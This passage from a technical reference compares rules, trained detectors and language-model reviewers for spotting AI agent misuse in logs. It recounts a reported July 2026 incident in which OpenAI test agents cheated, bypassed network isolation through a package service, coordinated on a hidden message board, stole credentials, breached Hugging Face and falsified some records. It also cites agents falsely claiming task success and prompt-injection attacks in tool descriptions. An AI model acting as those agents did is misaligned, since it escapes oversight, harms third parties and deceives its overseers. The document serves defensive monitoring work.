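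False-positive rates at the standard settings ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard classified the harmless message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence. It also flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Because each task involves several results, about 60% of tasks had at least one false alarm.

Liu also found that a detector that raised many false alarms on one set of agent tasks tended to do so on the other, so a team can learn something about false alarms from published tests. A detector called Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks in one test and all of the attacks in the customer-service set. An audit found no attacks from either set in its training data. Its makers trained it on text in the form that agents receive. Training on varied, realistic records may therefore transfer much better than training on one synthetic collection.

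Attackers can also control some of the cues these detectors learn. When Abbasi and colleagues altered one such cue, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the logistic regression with tool counts and to zero for the recurrent network.

The language-model reviewers did better on AgentDojo than any detector trained on AgentDrift. They read the user's request and the agent's actions but not the results of its calls, so neither the attack text nor most of the template wording could influence them directly. Their AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures may be somewhat too high because Meta had tested the reviewers' instructions on AgentDojo.

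At 2% prevalence, most of the Llama reviewer's alerts would still be false. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6%. The Claude reviewer flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, for a precision of 32%, but the test included so few harmless sessions that the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Its precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%, so the choice of test matters as much for reviewers as for trained detectors.

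The reviewers were better than the text classifier trained on AgentDojo at distinguishing failed attacks from successful ones. The classifier flagged 30.8% of AgentDojo's failed attacks, compared with 21.2% for the Llama version of the reviewer and 6.3% for the Claude version.

### Do trained detectors make rules obsolete?

Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) claim in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* that trained models make existing rules "largely obsolete". They studied the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does, where an attacker can plant instructions. Three trained text classifiers sorted all 142 test descriptions correctly. A set of keyword rules from Cisco's scanner found only ten of the 48 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged six of the 94 harmless ones.

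The classifiers did far better than these particular rules, but the test favoured the classifiers. Their training data came from the same sources as the test data, while the researchers deliberately left Cisco's rules unchanged. All the malicious descriptions came from one research collection and all the harmless ones from public software projects. A classifier could therefore score 100% by recognising where a description came from, much as Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier probably recognised AgentDrift's templates.

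The classifier that the researchers examined most closely relied on words such as "must" and "should", which they take as a sign that malicious descriptions give instructions. This pattern may hold for attacks in general or may only reflect the style of one collection, and testing on malicious descriptions from a different source would help show which. The researchers warn that their models may struggle with attacks that differ much from the training data.

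The classifier's perfect score on 142 descriptions also doesn't rule out false alarms. It raised none on the 94 harmless descriptions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.1% at 95% confidence. If 2% of descriptions were malicious and the classifier caught them all, as few as 39% of the descriptions it flagged could be malicious.

The study also does not cover activity logs. Cisco's rules search descriptions for suspicious words before an agent uses a tool, and do not check what the agent does afterwards. Text classifiers suit malicious descriptions because these are text, but a rule can count a burst of 20,000 file reads without any training.

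Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the vendor whose executive wrote the TechRadar piece, argues that fixed rules fail because two runs of the same workflow can produce completely different sequences of actions. It recommends learning normal behaviour instead. The objection is fair for a rule that requires steps in an exact order, but it matters much less for a rule that counts refusals.

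Exabeam publishes no error rates in the paper, and its product still depends on rules. The product usually needs about 14 days of activity to form a baseline, so for agents that exist for only a few hours, Exabeam relies on rules that need no learned behaviour. Its examples of detections for AI include an abnormal volume of requests and a user's first successful use of an agent's tool, which closely resemble the volume and first-use rules described earlier.

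The results from Abbasi and colleagues weaken the claim that trained detectors can replace rules, but they don't show that rules work better. The study did not test a volume rule, a failure rule or an unusual-resource rule. Its ten behaviour measurements include the number of calls in a session but not the number per hour, and none records refused requests or which resources the agent opened. The measurement closest to a volume rule, the number of calls alone, separated hijacked from harmless AgentDojo sessions with an AUROC of 0.675, which is better than guessing but worse than every detector trained on AgentDojo.

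The two collections contain only hijackings, so they also can't show whether either approach detects the use of a stolen token or a user who directs an agent to do harm. AgentDrift is entirely synthetic, and harmless sessions from a real company would probably include retry loops, migrations and month-end work that are missing from the synthetic ones.

A company could make the missing comparison on its own logs by running its rules and a trained detector silently on the same sessions, setting both to raise the same number of alerts a day, and counting how many staged misuse cases each finds. The staged cases should use different wording and tools from the training sessions, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising how the company wrote them.

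## Language models as reviewers of agent logs

A trained detector can fail when an agent's tools or tasks differ from those in its training data. A language-model reviewer avoids that problem because it needs no training on past sessions. A team gives a general-purpose model a log and written instructions that define misuse, and the model judges the activity. The two reviewers that Abbasi and colleagues tested worked this way.

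### From log entries to a verdict

Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, has described its own review system, which it plans to add to Cortex AI Gateway, a central layer for connecting, governing and monitoring agents. The company launched the gateway in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake debuts Cortex AI Gateway to govern and monitor enterprise AI agents* (2026).

The software first groups log entries into sessions and puts each session's messages, tool calls and results in order. If a session is too long for the model to read at once, the software splits it between events into overlapping pieces and later combines the findings into one result. Like checking every call separately, splitting gives long sessions more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session split into eight pieces has about an 8% chance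 of at least one.

The next step is to remove secrets. Snowflake replaces identities with aliases for the length of a session, so the model can tell that two actions came from the same account without learning whose it is. Credentials should probably get aliases too, because a switch from one token to another can be a sign of misuse. The software then scans for remaining sensitive data and withholds the whole session from the model if it finds any. A team that copies this design should track the withheld sessions, since nobody has reviewed them.

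The model then receives the user's request and the ordered actions. For the invented invoice session, these might be Ortiz's instruction to process the night's invoices, followed by the eight calls and their outcomes. Including the full results would show what data the agent obtained, but would also expose the model to any instructions planted in that data.

Snowflake requires an answer in a fixed format, with a decision, supporting evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score. A useful answer about the invoice session would include three claims: that processing invoices doesn't require personnel data, that the agent requested such data in lines 5 to 8, and that the last request succeeded. Because every event keeps its identifier, an investigator can check these claims against the original log.

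In Snowflake's system, a cheap model screens every session, and a more capable one examines those it flags, using added context such as the user's role and permissions. A person can then confirm the finding, mark the activity as legitimate or ask for more context. They must give a reason, and nobody can change the record afterwards.

The model sometimes returns an empty or garbled answer. Snowflake records this as a failure and either retries the review or sets the session aside as an exception. Treating a missing answer as "harmless" would hide the failure.

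### What a reviewer adds to counting

A reviewer's main advantage is that it can compare what an agent did with what the user asked for. In the earlier example, invoice-07 reads salary records on two nights. A rule that flags an agent's first use of a resource flags only the first night, when Ortiz's request justified the access. A reviewer that sees both requests has the information to flag only the second.

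A language model can review an agent's log from the agent's first day, because it can compare the calls with the request instead of a baseline. It can also use the meaning of a call's arguments to distinguish an email to the supplier named in the request from one to an unknown address, which a rule that counts emails cannot do.

Like any check against the task, a language model's review of the log can't show whether the user had the right to make the request unless the model is also given the user's role.

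A language model that reviews one session at a time also misses a job split among many agents and direct use of a stolen token. Detecting these still requires counting requests to each resource across agents and comparing the agent logs with the services' own logs.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake ran its detector on a fixed set of internal data, and reviewers examined 610 of the sessions it flagged. They looked at the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorization and the outcomes.

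| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |

The precision is 21/610, or about 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 5%. If all 28 uncertain sessions were misuse, the precision would rise to 8%. The confirmed cases included users who directed agents to do harm and agents that went beyond what users had requested. Some of these cases were attempts that other controls had blocked.

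These figures can't give the detector's recall, because the reviewers examined only flagged sessions. Recall would be 50% if the detector missed 21 other cases and 10% if it missed 189, and the 610 flagged sessions would look the same either way. The figures also can't give a false-positive rate, which requires the number of harmless sessions the detector didn't flag.

Snowflake says the results do not represent accuracy in production. The detector itself selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria, and 26 cases remained unresolved. The results probably also depend on the setting, because most of the false alerts came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. A company whose agents mainly process invoices would presumably have less of this work.

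Snowflake also found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, so raising the confidence threshold might remove real cases along with false ones. A precision of 3.4% is well above the 0.25% needed in the earlier cost example, but investigating 610 alerts at half an hour each would take about 305 hours.

Two other Snowflake trials suggest how much context can help. In one, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to test the company's security by attacking it. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took the authorized scope of their tests into account. This is the right result if they all stayed within that scope. But taking authorized scope into account can also hide misuse by someone whose authorization is too broad.

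The other trial covered about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff. The detector flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had stopped a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a search for machines on a network. One confirmed case in three is much better than 21 in 610, but this trial counted people instead of sessions, and three is too few for a reliable estimate.

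Three other models also reviewed every session, including those the detector had labeled harmless, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This check could reveal misuse the detector missed, unless all three models made the same mistake. Snowflake does not report a recall figure from this check.

Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal sessions a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. A small team can review that many, but a low flag rate could mean either few false alarms or many missed cases. Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast models in its plans for the system. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not very informative when misuse is rare. In the example company, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% accurate.

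### Two models against standard login rules

*From Noise to Signal*, published in August 2026, is one of the few direct comparisons of language models with rules. The researchers staged logins on a Linux computer and turned the activity into 75 scenarios, 51 labelled anomalous and 24 normal. They tested two small language models from 2024 against Wazuh, which applies written rules to security logs, and OpenSearch, which flags statistical departures from past activity. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's counts.

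| Detector | Anomalies found, of 51 | Recall | False alarms, of 24 | Interval for false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 88.2% (76% to 96%) | 2 | 1% to 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 68.6% (54% to 81%) | 1 | 0.1% to 21% |
| Wazuh | 16 | 31.4% (19% to 46%) | 1 | 0.1% to 21% |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 25.5% (14% to 40%) | 0 | 0% to 14% |

Llama and Qwen both found far more anomalies than Wazuh and OpenSearch, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Of the 20 least obvious anomalies, Llama found 16, Qwen 11, Wazuh four and OpenSearch three.

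The false-positive rates are much less certain. The study's 24 normal scenarios are too few to show which detector raises fewer false alarms, or whether any of them would be usable. If 2% of scenarios were anomalous, Llama's precision would be about 18% at the observed false-positive rate of 8.3%, and between about 6% and 64% across the interval in the table. The study reports a much higher precision, 95.7%, because two-thirds of its scenarios were anomalous.

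The recall comparison favours the models too. Wazuh ran its standard rules for remote and local logins, and six of them produced the 1,317 alerts listed in the study. Almost half of the alerts came from a rule for login attempts with a username that doesn't exist, and most of the rest recorded routine events such as the start of a session. None of the six rules counts failures over a time window or checks for a success after a run of failures.

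One of the study's anomalous scenarios is several failed logins followed by a success from the same address, which is exactly the pattern that the rule described earlier is written to detect. The study therefore shows only how a few standard rules performed, and a team that tuned its own rules could expect better results. OpenSearch used the Random Cut Forest algorithm, which scores how far new measurements differ from earlier ones. The researchers don't specify which measurements they gave it, so it is hard to tell whether a better choice would have caught more.

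The models also had an easier task. They read a plain-English description of each scenario instead of the log, so much of the work of finding related events was already done. Their instructions also listed seven signs to look for, including perfectly timed retries and addresses that change while other characteristics stay the same. The researchers did not test the models without these signs or on raw logs, and they acknowledge that the models' reasoning may not be the only cause of the higher recall.

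A third model, GPT-OSS 20B, shows how missing answers can distort results. It gave a valid answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios, and 21 of those answers were correct. The study reports no false alarms and an accuracy of 53.3% for this model, but both figures count its missing answers on 19 normal scenarios as correct. Scored this way, a model that never answered would also have no false alarms and an accuracy of 32%. GPT-OSS gave 29 valid answers in each of two repeat runs.

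### Agents that falsely claim success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that a language model did worse than a small trained detector at detecting a different problem, agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. For example, a customer-service agent might tell a traveller that a refund is on its way when the airline's database contains no refund.

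The agent has failed to do something, which is not misuse in the sense used here because misuse normally involves doing something harmful. The results are still useful because they show how a reviewer can misread a session.

Advani collected 9,876 customer-service sessions from agents built on eight model families and identified 616 false claims of success. The trained detector weighted the words in each session by TF-IDF and combined several hundred small decision trees into a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading sessions without the agent's final message, was the best of the language-model reviewers.

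| Share of sessions flagged | False claims found by the detector | False claims found by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

The table exaggerates the difference, because the two methods were tested on sets of sessions with different shares of false claims. At a flag rate of 10%, the detector's precision was 50% and the reviewer's was 58%. Combined with the recall figures, these values imply that false claims made up about 7% of the sessions in the detector's test and about 45% in the reviewer's. When 45% of sessions are false claims, even a perfect reviewer that flags only 10% of sessions can find at most about 22% of the false claims.

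The AUROC does not depend on the mixture, so it is a fairer comparison. It was about 0.83 for the detector on tasks it had not trained on and 0.64 for the reviewer. The detector was still clearly better, but by less than the figures of 72% and 13% suggest.

Three of the reviewers rated sessions as more likely to be complete when the agent's closing language was confident, whatever had happened in the session. Neither giving a reviewer the full task specification nor removing the agent's words solved this problem. In a second test, the reviewers saw only the agents' calls to apps and had to separate false claims from failures that the agents admitted. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani found that the reviewers treated long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

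When checking for misuse, it is safest to judge an agent by the recorded outcomes of its calls and to treat its own account as unverified. If invoice-07 reported at the end of its session that it had processed the invoices and accessed nothing else, line 8 of the log would contradict that report.

Like many trained detectors, this one does worse in a field it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to about 0.67, close to the reviewer's. A simpler version based on logistic regression recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field. The reviewers were also older models, and newer ones may do better.

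### Cost, delay and why rules usually go first

In Advani's study, the detector took 1.19 milliseconds per session on an ordinary processor and the language model took about four seconds. For the example company's 10,000 daily sessions, the detector would need about 12 seconds and the language model about 11 hours, which the company could manage by running several reviews at once. Checking each of the 480,000 daily calls separately would take 533 hours, so more than 22 reviews would have to run at all times.

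Waiting for a verdict also slows the agent down. A four-second review before every call would make an automatic tool loop take about 50% longer, at the pace Zheng and colleagues measured for such loops. Reviewing a session after it ends causes no delay, but comes too late to stop a short one like the invoice session.

Usually, rules or a small detector select which sessions the language model reads. This saves money on reviews and, more importantly, limits false alerts. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of misuse cases and 5% of harmless sessions, as in the earlier example of a second check, and each review costs six cents. The table combines this reviewer with the middle and low thresholds from the section on false alarms, where a false alert costs $25 and a missed case costs $10,000.

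| Arrangement | Sessions the model reads | Misuse cases found | False alerts for people | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at the middle threshold, no model | 0 | 4.0 | 100 | $12,500 |
| Middle threshold, then model | 104 | 3.6 | 5 | $14,100 |
| Low threshold, then model | 504 | 4.1 | 25 | $10,200 |
| Model reads everything | 10,000 | 4.5 | 500 | $18,100 |

Adding the model at the middle threshold raises the total cost, because the real cases it wrongly clears cost more than the analysts' time it saves. The model becomes worthwhile when the company also lowers the rule's threshold. The rule then passes on more real cases, and the model removes most of the extra false alerts. This would leave about 29 alerts a day to investigate, less than 15 hours of work, which the two analysts in the earlier example could finish.

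The model may also flag harmless sessions that trigger the rule. If it kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 5%, people would have about 104 alerts a day to review at the low threshold, as many as the middle threshold produces without a model.

The model reviews only the sessions that the rule flags, so it can't catch misuse that the rule misses. Sending it a small random sample of the other sessions would give some chance of finding such cases. At six cents per review, 100 extra reviews a day would cost $6.

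### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a product with this layered design. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the product reads agents' OpenTelemetry logs separately from the agents' work, so it doesn't slow them down. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer, apparently a language model, examines those sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

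Some of the threats it covers are also covered by the simple rules in this reference. It looks for excessive use of computing power or network capacity, endless retries, misuse of permissions, dangerous combinations of tools, and agents that abandon their assigned role. Counting calls can detect the first two reasonably well. The last two depend more on what the agent was supposed to do, so a reviewer is better suited to finding them.

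Companies still have to request access through a form, and the product works only with agents that are built with Google's development kit for Python, run on Google's Agent Runtime service and keep their logs in the United States. An administrator must also switch the product on for each agent. The logs have to include the text of prompts and responses, so a company that leaves this text out for privacy can't use the product.

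Google Cloud publishes no recall or false-positive rate for it in the overview.

Google still offers fixed rules alongside the product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the product works with a threat detector that looks for activity such as connections to known malicious addresses.

The product reviews calls after they run, so it can't stop a harmful one. Google offers a separate feature for that, semantic governance policies, which became available as a preview in June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The feature compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with business rules that the customer writes in plain English. In dry-run mode, it only records the calls it would have blocked. Since August, administrators have been able to monitor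 how often it allows or denies calls and how long each decision takes.

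## What the alerts showed in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies have since described what their monitoring found and how staff responded. These rare public accounts show how alerts like those described so far worked in a real incident.

The agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Many tried to cheat. They got online through the internal service that supplied them with software packages, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and compromised parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages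 on an unauthorized board inside the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with this kind of test.

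### June 27: a port sweep

On June 27, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert for a port sweep inside the research environment. A port sweep tries the same network port on many machines to see which ones respond. OpenAI does not describe the rule behind the alert in its technical report on the incident. Detectors usually find sweeps by counting how many different machines one source contacts in a short window. Such a rule measures volume by counting distinct resources instead of calls.

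Responders traced the sweep to a run of the hacking test ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One possible explanation is that a port sweep looks normal for agents told to find security flaws. Most of the sessions Snowflake's detector flagged were also authorized engineering or security work. But a hacking test doesn't explain why agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages. The agents had also gained administrator access to the package service the evening before, and responders seem to have discovered this only in July.

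### July 5: an outage

The agents' sustained heavy activity made the package service unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. The report's table of events gives a slightly different account, in which responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service.

This alert most resembles a volume rule whose threshold was in effect the load that broke the service. An alert based on the total number of requests from all agents to the service might have triggered earlier. OpenAI publishes no request counts, so we cannot tell how much earlier.

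This time the responders found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories and add-on programs that could run commands, which showed that someone had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day it rebuilt the service, blocked the functions that the agents had exploited and stopped giving new runs a credential that many earlier runs had shared.

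OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at the time of the repair, although responders had found it on June 27.

### July 19: unusual identity-related calls

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The monitoring tool had detected unusual identity-related calls (those dealing with accounts, roles and credentials) from the package service's roles. "Unusual" suggests that the tool compared the calls with past activity, which would make the alert similar to one from an unusual-resource rule. Google Cloud's rule for an agent that looks up its own permissions covers similar behaviour.

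The calls were part of an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. That intrusion had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym and then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and this led OpenAI to realise that the two cases were connected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

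The agents gained much more access between the alert and the response:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
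| 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an intruder with these credentials might be able to interfere with later alerts.

### Shared accounts and valid credentials

Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the package service by design. If a log identifies callers only by credential, those agents look like one very busy user. A rule can't count one agent's calls or compare them with that agent's baseline unless the log also identifies the run.

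A rule that flags unusual resource access would also have had difficulty, because the agents were supposed to use the package service. They set up the first message board with the credential they had been given, without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, they set up another board, which METR says needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

A rule that checked the type of request might have done better. If agents normally only downloaded packages, an agent writing a file of its own would have been unusual. The rule would have had to ignore the copies that the service itself stores when agents request packages. OpenAI dates the first known case of an agent writing its own file to April 20, almost 12 weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

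Dividing the work among many agents also kept each one's average activity low. The 1,200 agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 58 each. The earlier example limit of 60 calls an hour would rarely catch an agent posting at that pace, although individual agents may have posted in bursts and also made other calls. Together, they made about 570 posts an hour across the service. Even that might not have looked unusual, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, all of which could download packages from the same place.

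At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. On July 10, one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, and shared them on the message board. Rules that flag failed authentication don't catch the use of valid credentials, so Hugging Face would have needed another sign of misuse, such as an account doing things its owner had never done.

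### Requests that the controls refused

OpenAI's report mentions several requests that failed or were refused:

- On July 6, soon after the package service was back online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed.
- On July 9, network controls denied an agent access to the internet. The agent then got around them through the package service.
- Later that day, attempts to gain administrator privileges in the package service failed.
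- During the intrusion, Hugging Face's systems denied one agent's attempts to list more of a cluster's resources and read its secrets.

OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these raised an alert, but it dates its detection of suspicious activity to July 19.

The three attempts on July 6 returned code 400, which means the service rejected the requests as invalid. A rule that counted only 401 and 403 responses would have missed them.

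The July 9 denial was followed by a successful connection, which is close to the pattern flagged by an earlier rule, failures followed by a success. But the network controls refused the first attempt, and the second went through the package service. A rule could connect the two only if the company kept both sets of records together and could match them to the same agent. The rule would also have had to alert after a single denial.

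Hugging Face said that most of the agents' actions "failed" and "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026). Many of these failures may have been commands that didn't work rather than requests that a service denied, so they don't show how well a rule for denied requests would have performed.

### Hugging Face's triage

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate important signals from everyday noise in its security tools. Correlating several signals exposed the compromise, an approach similar to the combined rules described earlier.

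After the attack, Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an online replay, gives a total of 17,613 actions. Hugging Face's detectors did not have this full record during the attack. The agents had launched the intrusion from a hijacked test environment on another company's servers. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that environment and matched them to its own.

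noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by an IT company, gives the daily figures. The number of actions rose from 1,135 on July 10 to 7,677 on July 11. A rule with a threshold of three times the previous day's count would easily have caught a jump that large, but only if Hugging Face could have counted all those actions at the time. The 3,779 actions on July 9 mostly concerned the escape from OpenAI's environment and preparations for the attack, so Hugging Face probably had little or no record of them.

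Even complete logs can be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A team that plans to use a language-model reviewer should test it on records of real attacks before it needs one, since a model that handles ordinary sessions well may refuse to analyse the most serious ones.

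Accounts differ on what went wrong during detection. TryHackMe, a security training site, says the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or call the on-call team, which delayed the response. According to noze, the signals were not correlated. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports TryHackMe on this point. TryHackMe and noze agree that the alert's severity was too low.

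The timing made a delay more harmful. July 11 was a Saturday, and by OpenAI's account the agents went from running their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of data from a Hugging Face machine and the last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, though this will help only if the system rates the next attack as high-severity.

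### Did detection fail, or did the response?

The main evidence for a failure of detection comes from the days between July 8 and July 19. OpenAI's report mentions no alert from the company's monitoring while the agents were using the internet, attacking Hugging Face and taking control of the package service for a second time. The alert that eventually came was about different activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes poor visibility into agents' actions as perhaps the biggest lesson.

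OpenAI's analysis partly supports this reading. The company had monitored the reasoning its models write while they work, but mostly for internal coding agents, not research agents. It says its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident and gives no false-positive rate for the monitor.

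There is stronger evidence that the response failed first. On May 26, a month before the port sweep, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders found the board again and let the run continue. On July 5, they found that the agents had taken over an important service, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

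A more sensitive detector would not have fixed these problems, because people already had the information. Stopping a test is also less disruptive than suspending an agent that serves customers. By the comparison used earlier for automatic suspension, even a modest chance of serious misuse would have justified stopping the run on June 27.

The delay may also have made the later misuse more likely. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while the message board and the route to the internet were still available. Agents running that model set up the new board on July 8.

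OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, so weekend staffing may have played a part. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

The assessment by METR and Redwood Research can't settle who knew what after each alert, so that account comes from OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the assessment and OpenAI's report both came out on August 26. The assessment's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. But OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside the scope of their work, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

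METR also reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, always on a small scale. A falsified record could show a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors finally read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record. A company that relied on agents' own transcripts would be less able to detect misuse.

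OpenAI's response seems to have been a more serious failure than Hugging Face's. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June, or kept them stopped after July 5 until it understood how the agents were communicating, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have happened. Without alerts after July 8, nobody at OpenAI was in a position to stop it. The evidence suggests that Hugging Face's system detected the attack but did not mark it as urgent.

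### What OpenAI is changing

Several of OpenAI's planned changes to monitoring correspond to methods described earlier:

| Change | Similar method |
|---|---|
| The same basic monitoring of identities, networks and administrative activity across research environments | Complete logs |
| Alerts for attempts to get around network restrictions, including unsuccessful ones | Failure rules |
| Monitoring the amount of traffic on approved connections | Volume rules |
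| More sensors on individual machines to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain privileges | Departures from normal |
| Tripwires based on deception | Decoys |
| Automatic probes that regularly check whether controls work | Planted test cases |

Alerts for failed attempts could have drawn attention to the refusals on July 6 and 9. The announcement gives no thresholds for any of these changes.

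OpenAI is also extending its reasoning monitor and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitor looks for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. It can detect an agent's intention to do something forbidden before any tool call appears in the activity log, but only if the agent writes that intention down.

OpenAI is changing how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags worrying activity, and to page someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

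Under this policy, uncertainty is a reason to stop. If its 30-minute limit had applied to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and someone had been paged at once, then unless staff had ruled out misuse, the tests would have paused by about 12:33, more than two hours before the theft of the 956 secrets.

The policy could also stop a lot of harmless research. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs while investigating the incident, which gives an idea of how many a monitor would have to check. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a monitor would raise 100 false alerts for every million harmless runs, and staff would have half an hour to clear each one that paged them.

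OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who has authority to pause a test. If that rule had been in place on June 27, staff would have had to escalate the discovery of the message board, whatever the on-call staff thought of the port sweep.
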